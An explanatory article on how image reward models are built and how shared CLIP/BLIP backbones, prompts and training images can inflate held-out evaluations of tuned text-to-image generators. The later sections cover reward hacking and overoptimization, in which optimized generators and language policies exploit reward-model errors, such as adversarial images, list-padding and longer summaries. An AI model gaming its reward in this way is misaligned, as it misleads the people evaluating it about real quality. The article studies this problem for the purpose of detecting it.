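# Shared encoders and training data in image reward models, and what they do to held-out evaluation

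## How reward models tune and test image generators

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on a very large set of captioned images and often tune it afterwards so that people like its pictures better. Tuning requires judgements on thousands of images, more than most groups can pay people to rate, so developers use a reward model, a network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score meant to predict how much people will like it. They tune the generator to increase one score, the training reward, and then check that the gain is real with another, the held-out reward, which played no part in the tuning. Both rewards are only estimates of true quality, meaning how good people who see the images and prompts judge them to be.

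### Generators and encoders

The generators tuned with reward models are mostly diffusion models. Training mixes known amounts of random noise into a clean image x₀ over T steps, until almost only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise x_T and uses the network to remove a little at a time, often over about 50 steps, until a clean image is left. The network also receives the prompt as input at every step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open diffusion model, works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, and several tuning methods depend on this. The training objective is to match the training images, and it takes no account of what people like. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026),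 in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, attribute wrong object counts, wrong colours and blurry output to that objective.

A reward model needs a way to represent pictures and sentences so that they can be compared. CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, provides one. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A batch of N images and their N captions has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) of the vectors in the real pairings and lowers it in the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batches of 32,768 each contain more than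 a billion false pairings. After training, the similarity between a picture's vector and a sentence's vector measures how well the sentence fits the picture, though the training used no human votes on which picture was nicer.

BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce Research, combines image and text earlier than CLIP, whose two encoders exchange no information before the final comparison. BLIP adds cross-attention layers to the text encoder, so the representation of each word can draw on parts of the image. A small output layer then classifies the image and text as matched or unmatched. BLIP learns this task alongside caption writing and a contrastive comparison much like CLIP's. To deal with poor web captions, its developers fine-tuned one copy of the network to write new captions and another to discard captions, old or new, that did not fit their images, then trained a fresh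 model on what remained. BLIP and CLIP therefore differ in architecture and in how clean their data are, but both learn mainly from images and text on the web, and both use a contrastive objective.

Developers usually build a reward model from a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP or BLIP, called the backbone. They fine-tune the encoder on human judgements or add a small scoring layer on top.

### Learning from preference pairs

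Most of those judgements are preference pairs, each made up of two images for one prompt and a human vote for the better one. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered pairs through a web application. A user writes a prompt, receives two images and picks one or declares a tie; the application then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of k images without ties contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so nine images yield 36.

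PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their votes, shows the arithmetic plainly. The score of image y for prompt x is the inner product of CLIP's two vectors multiplied by a learned constant T:

s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T

For two images y₁ and y₂, a softmax converts the scores into a predicted probability that a person will choose y₁:

p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

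If the scores s₁ and s₂ are 21 and 20, dividing top and bottom by exp(20) gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose y₁. If the user did choose y₁, the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the user chose y₂, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the training step adjusts the weights to lower s₁ relative to s₂. For a tie, the target is half and half, and the loss is about 0.12 because the prediction favored y₁ too strongly. Over several hundred thousand votes, these corrections turn a measure of how well a picture fits its caption into a measure of which picture people prefer.

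Under the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, the predicted probability that the first of two images for the same prompt is preferred is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are their scores and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 121 and 120 give the same result as any other pair one point apart. A raw score therefore has no natural zero, and a gain of one point on one reward model is not comparable with a gain of one point on another.

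A vote also doesn't show whether the winning image follows the prompt more closely, looks better, or both. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, argue that a network can therefore predict many votes correctly from style alone, without parsing what the picture contains. The LAION aesthetic predictor learned from ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 instead of from pairs, and it ignores the prompt.

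### Three ways to raise a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which means generating several images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The generator's weights don't change, so every image is one the untuned generator could have produced. Kirstain and colleagues vary the starting noise and the wording around the prompt to widen the choice. The method requires generating n images for every one kept, which is why Xu and colleagues call generating and then filtering expensive and inefficient.

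Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of images users see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of language models, quantifies this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Because the logarithm grows slowly, picking from larger batches is a mild form of optimization.

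The common reward models are differentiable, so a stronger form can use their gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) pass this gradient back through the image, the decoder and the denoising steps into the generator's weights. This long chain takes a lot of memory, so they adjust only a small set of added weights, and in some versions they follow the gradient through only the last step or the last few. Xu and colleagues take a related shortcut in their method, ReFL. They stop denoising at a randomly chosen late step, have the network predict the finished image in one go, score that prediction, and send the gradient back through that single step.

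The reward model's gradient can also be used to adjust the starting noise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) freezes the generator and optimizes the noise for one prompt at a time, for up to 50 rounds, to raise the image's score. It uses generators that make an image in a single step, because a gradient that passes through many steps tends to explode or vanish. A second term in the objective keeps the noise near the magnitude the generator was trained on. Eyring and colleagues stop the search well before it reaches the optimum, because full optimization would produce adversarial images, which exploit the reward model instead of pleasing people.

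Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next; the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished picture. The generator draws each cleaner image at random from a bell-shaped distribution that its network predicts, so the probability of every step is known exactly. The update then takes this form:

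gradient = average over samples of [ sum over steps of ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) × r(x₀, c) ]

Here c is the prompt and r is the score. The update makes every step that led to an image more probable, in proportion to the image's score. Because the update uses only the value of r, the score can come from anything that returns a number, including an object detector or the size of the image file. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as algorithms in use. PPO clips each update so that the generator does not change too much at once. To limit change further, many recipes maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator, where β controls how far the generator can drift.

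These routes expose the reward model's mistakes to different degrees. Best-of-n can find only mistakes that appear in the untuned generator's samples. A gradient pushes the generator toward whatever raises the score, whether or not the images improve. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) relays the hypothesis that gradient methods are therefore more prone to exploiting the reward model's mistakes than reinforcement learning, which uses only the scores of finished images.

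### When the score stops tracking quality

Gao and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is an instance of this law, in which the training reward is raised past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Papers on image generation more often call this reward hacking, but their definitions differ. *GARDO* (2025) gives a strict formal definition, in which the generator that maximizes the training reward has lower true quality than the untuned generator. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as scores increasing while people judge the images worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, count a plateau in true quality as well as a decline. This wider definition is more useful because a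 score that rises while the images get no better is already misleading.

A small calculation from Gao and colleagues explains part of the mechanism. Let the score be true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, with the error zero on average. Then the expected true quality of an output lies above the mean by the score's excess multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

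If quality and error have equal variance, a picture that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, because choosing for a high score partly means choosing for lucky errors. In this model, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that for quality to fall, the errors must have some other distribution or some other process must be at work. One possible cause is that a reward model learns from votes on images made by ordinary generators, and tuning can lead a generator to make images unlike any of those, where no votes tied the score to human opinion. For example, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models can encourage garbled text that nobody requested.

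The training reward cannot detect any of this, because it rises whether or not the images improve. Human votes would show whether they do. Xu and colleagues call human evaluation the touchstone, but add that labour costs limit it and that it is hard to scale. The expense grows quickly, for reasons that Gao and colleagues give in the language setting. Detecting small differences between systems takes many votes, and tracking quality during optimization means measuring repeatedly. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to label the comparisons, and its labels defined the truth that a smaller reward model had to learn.

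Researchers who tune image generators also optimize one reward and then report others. Hong and colleagues track several scores while training on one or two of them, and *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025), whose method rewrites the prompt without changing the generator, includes a held-out reward evaluation. But the gold model of Gao and colleagues was the truth by construction, since it had produced the labels. A held-out image reward is only a second fallible estimate of what people like, and it usually comes from the same short list of public models as the training reward. The developers of those models encouraged their use for both training and evaluation. Kirstain and colleagues recommend PickScore for evaluating generators and also propose it as a training signal, and Xu and colleagues offer ImageReward as an evaluation metric in the paper that introduces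 ReFL.

When tuning raises a generator's score on reward model A, the images may have improved, or tuning may have found images that A overrates. A second reward model, B, can help distinguish these cases if its errors are unrelated to A's. Images that A overrates then have no particular reason to score well on B, so a rise in B's score is evidence of real improvement. But if B shares A's backbone or learned from votes on the same images, it may well overrate the same images as A, and its score would then rise whether or not the images had improved. If B were a copy of A, the rise in its score would add no information. How much a rise in B's score shows therefore depends on how closely B resembles A, and that depends first on what the common reward models are made from.

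## What the common image reward models are built from

Most of the training and held-out rewards in papers that tune image generators come from five models: CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2. CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor leave the released weights of their backbone unchanged, while ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 fine-tune theirs on human votes.

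Several networks are called CLIP, so the name alone doesn't identify an encoder. The image encoder in each is a vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In a label such as ViT-L/14, the letter gives the network's size (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the number gives the patch width in pixels. OpenAI released ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. ViT-H/14 comes from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trained its own networks by CLIP's method. ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 therefore have similar designs but share no weights.

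### Two scores that leave CLIP unchanged

In *CLIPScore* (2021), Hessel and colleagues proposed a way to grade image captions without human-written captions for comparison. The score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image, v, and its vector for the text, c, on a stretched scale:

CLIP-S(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

*Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies CLIPScore to traffic scenes, explains that the factor of 2.5 maps similarities between 0 and 0.4 onto the range from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative similarity and replaced negative values with zero only as a precaution. They used ViT-B/32 and cautioned that their scaling suits only that encoder, since a larger CLIP could produce a different spread of values.

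CLIPScore has the same blind spots as the CLIP model it uses. The calculation works with any CLIP model, and researchers use different ones. The CLIP baseline in Kirstain and colleagues' paper, for example, uses OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. Two papers that report a "CLIP score" may therefore have used different networks.

LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets, built its aesthetic predictor to find attractive pictures in LAION-5B, its collection of billions of captioned web images. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes two versions. The first is a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an image's CLIP vector. LAION fitted it to 5,000 images that people had rated by how much they liked them. (The number is 4,000 in LAION's dataset notes.)

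The second version was trained on three sets of rated images. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a set of AI-generated images, supplied 176,000 image-rating pairs, and LAION added 15,000 logos. The third set, AVA, has 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, most with several ratings each. Schuhmann and his colleagues also tried networks with several layers, and some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. They kept a linear model because in their "subjective view" the images it ranked highest looked best.

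In IQA-PyTorch, a toolbox for measuring image quality, the module *pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* is documented as a small multi-layer network on top of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. On that description, only the small network learned from ratings. It can reweight what CLIP's vector contains but can't recover anything CLIP left out, so two images with the same CLIP vector get the same score, however different they look to a person.

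### Three models fitted to votes

ImageReward uses BLIP, with a ViT-L image encoder and a 12-layer text encoder, and a small network turns BLIP's output into a score. Xu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly, so they froze 70% of the transformer layers and trained the rest.

Xu and colleagues also tested how much the backbone matters. Trained on votes for about 8,000 prompts, a version built on CLIP predicted 62.98% of held-out votes and a version built on BLIP predicted 65.14%. With only 1,000 prompts, the BLIP version reached 63.07%, about the same as the CLIP version with eight times as many. They suggest that BLIP did better because its developers cleaned its training captions and because its text encoder can use image features.

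The prompts for ImageReward came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users and the resulting images. Xu and colleagues picked 10,000 prompts, using a method that favors variety, and had annotators rank the existing images. This produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. The annotators came through a professional data company, and each had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers.

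ImageReward's annotators rated every image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity (realistic, pleasing and free of errors) and harmlessness before ranking the set. They were instructed to put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment in most cases, though an image that clearly matched the prompt better could still win if it was only slightly worse in the other respects. ImageReward therefore learned from votes that favored well-made images by design. The votes were also noisy. On a separate set of 40 prompts, two annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often.

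Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore by fine-tuning OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. They trained it for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 512,000 examples in total, which is less than one full pass through the data. To stop a few popular prompts from dominating, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurred.

The users came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and judged the images without set criteria. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, with different settings for how strongly the generator follows the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues stress that users, unlike hired annotators, know what picture they had in mind. When they asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, the friends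 and colleagues scored 68.0% and PickScore scored 70.5%.

HPS v2's developers also started from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which they fine-tuned on their own Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2). They took prompts from DiffusionDB and from COCO Captions, which contains plain descriptions of everyday photographs, and used ChatGPT to help clean them to reduce bias.

Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Reward*, compared HPD v2 with other datasets to build a reward model for Picsart, an image-editing platform. They count 798,000 pairs, 430,000 images and 104,000 prompts in HPD v2. The images came from nine text-to-image generators and from COCO's photographs. Fifty-seven professional annotators, seven of whom checked the others' work, voted on image quality and alignment with the text.

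An earlier model, HPS, learned from choices by members of Stability AI's Discord server, so its results don't carry over to HPS v2. In February 2024, tgxs002, the GitHub account that publishes the model's code, announced a later version, HPS v2.1, in the *HPS v2* repository. It said the new version was trained on "higher quality datasets" but didn't name them.

| Score | Backbone | Part that learned from people | Human judgements | Prompts | Images | Who judged, and on what |
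|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | None | None | None | Nobody |
| LAION aesthetic predictor, version 2 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Small model on top of the image vector | Ratings of 176,000 SAC images, 15,000 logos and up to 250,000 photographs | Not used in scoring | AI-generated images, logos, photographs | Raters giving 1 to 10 for how much they liked an image |
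| ImageReward | BLIP with ViT-L | Scoring network and 30% of transformer layers | 136,892 pairs | 8,878 from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Hired annotators; alignment, fidelity, harmlessness |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP itself | 583,747 examples, including ties | 37,523 from users of the web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | 4,375 users; personal preference |
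| HPS v2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP itself | 798,000 pairs | 104,000 from COCO Captions and DiffusionDB | Nine generators, plus COCO photographs | 57 hired annotators; image quality and text alignment |

The three sets of votes come from groups of very different sizes. Isajanyan and colleagues count 24 annotators for ImageReward, which works out to about 5,700 pairs each. If the 50 HPD v2 annotators who weren't checkers did all the voting, each accounts for about 16,000 pairs. A Pick-a-Pic user accounts for about 130 on average. One annotator's habits can therefore affect HPS v2 and ImageReward much more than one user's can affect PickScore, although the hired annotators followed common rules.

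### What each pair shares

No two of the five scores are known to have been trained on the same human judgements. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 each have their own set of votes, and PickScore is the only one of the five known to have been trained on the Pick-a-Pic votes. HPS v2.1's unnamed datasets could include votes that another reward model also used.

The overlaps lie elsewhere, in the encoders and the prompts.

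| Pair | Encoder | Prompts and images |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPS v2 | Same starting weights | Different prompt sources; separately collected images |
| HPS v2, ImageReward | Different (CLIP and BLIP) | Both take prompts from DiffusionDB; HPS v2 has images from other generators |
| PickScore, ImageReward | Different | Different prompts; both have images from the Stable Diffusion family |
| Aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore | Two OpenAI networks with the same training method; identical weights if CLIPScore uses ViT-L/14 | None |
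| Aesthetic predictor with PickScore or HPS v2 | CLIP design only | No common prompt source |
| CLIPScore with PickScore or HPS v2 | CLIP design only; the same starting weights if CLIPScore uses ViT-H/14 | None |
| ImageReward with the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore | Different | No common prompt source |

PickScore and HPS v2 are the most closely related, because they started as the same network and diverged only when trained on votes. Kirstain and colleagues finished that training for PickScore in under an hour on eight graphics processors. PickScore therefore probably learned most of what it represents about a picture before that training, and this part is the most likely to match HPS v2.

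HPS v2 and ImageReward were both trained on data that includes DiffusionDB prompts, but they probably share few of the same ones. ImageReward uses 8,878 of the collection's 1.8 million prompts. Even if all 104,000 prompts in HPD v2, the HPS v2 dataset, had come from DiffusionDB and both teams had chosen at random, only about 500 prompts would appear in both datasets. The datasets do share a style of prompt. Many DiffusionDB prompts add phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed" to improve the picture, and Xu and colleagues found that annotators' ratings generally rose with the proportion of such phrases. Annotators for both datasets judged pictures generated from the prompts of users who wrote this way.

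Pick-a-Pic's prompts are also fairly similar to ImageReward's. Isajanyan and colleagues drew 6,000 prompts each from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's data and Picsart's, kept the first five words of each prompt, and sorted them by meaning into 173 clusters. They then compared how the datasets were distributed over the clusters using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.35 between Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, 0.6 between Picsart and Pick-a-Pic, and 0.8 between Picsart and ImageReward. HPD v2 is missing because its developers had not yet released the training set. Cutting prompts to five words removes most of the style phrases, which tend to come at the end, so the test mainly compares subjects.

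ImageReward and PickScore were trained on separate sets of votes, and each predicts its own kind of voter better than the other does. On Pick-a-Pic's test pairs, PickScore predicted 70.5% of choices and ImageReward predicted 61.1%, barely more than the 60.8% that Kirstain and colleagues got from ViT-H/14 before any fine-tuning. On ImageReward's test set, ImageReward scored 65.14% and PickScore scored 62.78%. These results are some evidence that a second reward model can add information.

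Developers have since used Pick-a-Pic's votes to tune generators directly and to train some newer reward models on other backbones. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the user identifiers in the first version of the dataset to fit separate rewards to the 631 people with the most pairs. A held-out reward from outside the five may therefore have learned from the same votes as PickScore, even if it has a different encoder.

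### How well a plain aesthetic score predicts the votes

Su and colleagues argue that style alone can predict many votes. The LAION aesthetic predictor can be used to test this because it ignores the prompt. Isajanyan and colleagues report such a test on four datasets. They checked whether the predictor gave the winning image in each pair the higher score, and did the same with an untuned CLIP. The Picsart dataset pairs an image that many users had reused in their own edits with an image for the same prompt that nobody had reused.

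| Dataset | LAION aesthetic score | CLIP alignment score | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 72.6% | 62.5% | 50% |
| ImageReward | 57.35% | 54.82% | 50% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Picsart Image-Social | 55.3% | 51.9% | 50% |

The last column matters because the rows don't use the same scale. The Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward figures match those in the original papers, and Kirstain and colleagues score Pick-a-Pic with partial credit for ties. A model earns one point for matching the user's verdict and half a point if either the user or the model, but not both, calls a tie. A model that calls every pair a tie therefore earns a full point on real ties and half a point on the rest, which puts it above 50%. The guessing rate of 56.8% would fit a test set with ties in about 14% of pairs. The aesthetic predictor's 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic is therefore no better than chance,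 while its 57.35% on ImageReward's data is about seven points above chance. The CLIP column also mixes encoders, since the Pick-a-Pic figure comes from ViT-H/14.

Even so, HPD v2 stands out, because the aesthetic predictor picks the winner in nearly three out of four of its pairs. Isajanyan and colleagues use the table mainly to argue that Picsart's votes reflect something other than fidelity and alignment, but its top row is more informative about HPS v2. A model trained on HPD v2 can predict most of the votes by rewarding the same qualities as the aesthetic predictor. If HPS v2 learned to do this, tuning a generator on it should raise the generator's aesthetic score almost automatically, and the rise would be weak evidence of how well the images follow their prompts.

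The figure doesn't show that the annotators ignored the prompt. It may be partly explained by image quality being one of their explicit criteria. The choice of images may also have contributed, since nine generators of uneven ability and a set of real photographs will produce many pairs in which one picture is plainly better made. A voter who cares about both quality and alignment will often choose that picture anyway. Such large gaps in quality are probably rarer in Pick-a-Pic, which compares images from a few fairly similar generators, and in ImageReward, which compares images from Stable Diffusion. Under either explanation, HPS v2 is trained on preferences that depend heavily on how an image looks.

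The reward models did only moderately well on Picsart's pairs. PickScore predicted 62.6% correctly, ImageReward 60.48% and HPS v2 59.4%. Isajanyan and colleagues' own model, a CLIP fine-tuned on Picsart data, reached 69.7%. They attribute PickScore's lead over ImageReward and HPS v2 to its training on votes from real users, but the lead is small and the three models differ in many other ways.

### The generators have the same ancestors

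CLIP and the aesthetic predictor were also used in building the generators that researchers tune. Stable Diffusion 1.x encodes prompts with the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained together with the image encoder that the aesthetic predictor uses. The images the generator produces for a phrase therefore depend on the same training that determined which images CLIP matches to that phrase.

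The aesthetic predictor also helped choose Stable Diffusion's training images. Schuhmann and his colleagues used it to score the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and made subsets at several cut-offs. About 600 million image-text pairs, roughly a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1 on this subset. People who vote on its images, including the Stable Diffusion images in ImageReward's dataset, are therefore comparing outputs of a model that had learned from pictures the predictor favored before any tuning.

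Some tuning recipes also use the aesthetic predictor to select training images. To keep the generator from drifting while it learns from ImageReward, Xu and colleagues mix in ordinary training on 625,000 LAION-5B images selected by aesthetic score, the same number as in Schuhmann's subset with scores of 6.5 or higher. Isajanyan and colleagues add a LAION-5B subset of the same size when they tune a generator on their own reward model. If a generator tuned this way scores higher on the aesthetic predictor, part of the gain may come from training on images that already scored high on it, so the predictor is no longer a fully held-out reward.

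## Why a shared error lifts a held-out score

A small statistical model illustrates how much a shared backbone or similar training data can inflate a held-out score. The model is the author's own, and its round numbers are not estimates for any real reward model.

### Two rewards with a mistake in common

Suppose that a training reward A and a held-out reward B each equal true quality plus two errors:

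A = q + s + a

B = q + s + b

Here q is the true quality of an image. The shared error s is the part of the two rewards' mistakes that is the same in both, whatever its cause. The private errors a and b each affect only one reward. For example, overrating blurred backgrounds is part of s if both A and B do it, and part of a if only A does. All four quantities vary from image to image as independent normal variables with mean zero.

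Now suppose someone generates many images and keeps those that score x above the average on A. Each component of A accounts for a part of x in proportion to its variance, so the kept images have, on average:

rise in q = x · var(q) / var(A)

rise in s = x · var(s) / var(A)

where var(A) = var(q) + var(s) + var(a). The selection doesn't change b, which is unrelated to anything in A. B therefore rises by the sum of the two lines above, and the part of its rise that is real is

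var(q) / (var(q) + var(s))

Both x and var(a) drop out, so the real fraction is the same under mild and severe selection and doesn't depend on A's private error. Gao and colleagues' formula for a single reward has the same form, but its denominator includes all of the reward's error. Testing on B removes A's private error but leaves the shared error.

If true quality, the shared error and each private error all have variance 1, then A has variance 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Selecting images two standard deviations above the mean on A raises A by 3.46, and true quality, the shared error and A's private error each contribute 1.15 of that. B, the held-out score, rises by 2.31, half from true quality and half from the shared error. Without the shared error, A has variance 2, and the same selection raises A by 2.83 and both B and true quality by 1.41. So the held-out score rises less,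 although the images improve more.

| var(q) | var(s) | var(a) and var(b) | Rise in A | Rise in B | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.46 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.46 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

In the third row, A is exactly as accurate as in the first, but all of its error is private. True quality rises by 1.15 in both rows, so the only effect of sharing the error is to double the rise in B.

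In the fourth row, both rewards rise exactly as they do in the first row, yet true quality rises twice as much. The transfer ratio, which is B's rise when A is optimized divided by B's rise when B is optimized directly, is 0.67 in both cases. No analysis of A and B alone can tell these cases apart, because q and s enter both scores in the same way. Human votes could, and so could a third reward that is free of s. Measured transfer between image rewards such as PickScore and HPS v2 likewise combines real improvement with shared error.

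### Why a fall says more than a rise

In this model, selecting on A never lowers true quality on average, because q always accounts for a positive share of x. Quality can fall only if optimization leaves the range of ordinary images, where the variances above no longer apply. Gradient methods and reinforcement learning can leave that range.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes falls of this kind. A proxy reward can correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy (the system before optimization), yet optimizing the proxy can leave the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is commute time. The two correlate under typical human driving, but the policy optimized for speed does worse on the true reward than human drivers do.

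A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), describes the earlier paper's remedy, a penalty that keeps the optimized policy close to the original when the correlation is weak. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that the correlation between pairs of judges can't show how often they all fail together. A high correlation between two image rewards on ordinary pictures is therefore poor evidence of how they behave on heavily tuned ones.

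Outside the ordinary range, the change in B is still the sum of the changes in q, s and b. Suppose tuning on A raises the shared error s by 1 and leaves b unchanged. If B rises by 0.5, true quality q has fallen by 0.5, even though the held-out test looks like a success. If B falls by 0.5, q has fallen by 1.5. Whenever tuning raises s and leaves b unchanged, a fall in B means true quality fell by at least as much, but B can rise whether the images got better or worse.

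A fall in B's score doesn't prove that the images got worse, because b can move too. A reward trained on votes for glossy digital art might underrate a style that people would like but that was rare in its training data. But for a fall to be misleading, B must underrate the new images by enough to outweigh any real improvement and shared error in them. A rise can be misleading because of shared error alone, which optimizing A tends to increase.

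### Ensembles of language reward models

The closest controlled evidence on shared error comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied how much two reward models had in common. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights and the text sampled from a common corpus. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing summaries consistent with their source. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data.

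Their best-of-n results measure transfer directly. At the largest size, the average Reddit summary scored 0.67. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.88 on average. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored that pick 2.63, and those from a different pretraining run scored it 2.35. The transfer ratios are therefore 0.89 with shared pretraining and 0.76 without it. Picking the best of only two summaries gives almost the same ratios, 0.90 and 0.76, which fits the simple model, where the ratio doesn't depend on the strength of selection.

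The difference between 0.89 and 0.76 comes from changing only the random seed. The models still share an architecture, a text corpus and human votes, so the 0.76 probably includes shared error too, and it does not measure real improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues then asked whether combining reward models helps. An ensemble scores each output by combining its members' scores, for example by taking the mean. They compared pretrain ensembles, whose five members came from different pretraining runs, with finetune ensembles, whose members shared one. Each reward model or ensemble selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries. A larger T5 reward model, used as the evaluator, scored the selected summary above one from the unoptimized model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble.

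Under reinforcement learning, which moves a model further from its starting point, the evaluator's scores sometimes fell. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving the penalty for drift from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for finetune ensembles that averaged their members, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for pretrain ensembles. More varied members made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it.

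The evaluator was trained on the same votes as the reward models it was checking, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those votes. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with the tuned model's win rate falling as it drifted further from the original. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overestimate performance. They raise a related objection to a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, then tuned a language model with one and evaluated it with the other. But both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so the measured gap may have understated the hacking.

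Some faults persisted with every ensemble. On the assistant task, about 8% of answers in the preference data contained lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, roughly half did, both for the pretrain ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. Models tuned for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Tuning can move a model's outputs to regions where all members "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner", so their agreement is mistaken for confidence.

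The illustration with unit variances gives the same limit. Averaging five rewards that share true quality q and error s cuts the variance of the private error from 1 to 0.2. Selecting two standard deviations above the mean reward then raises true quality by 1.35, compared with 1.15 for one reward. Even infinitely many rewards would raise it by only 1.41, because averaging doesn't reduce s. Without shared error, the limit would be 2. Pretraining each member separately helps by turning some shared error into private error, which averaging can reduce.

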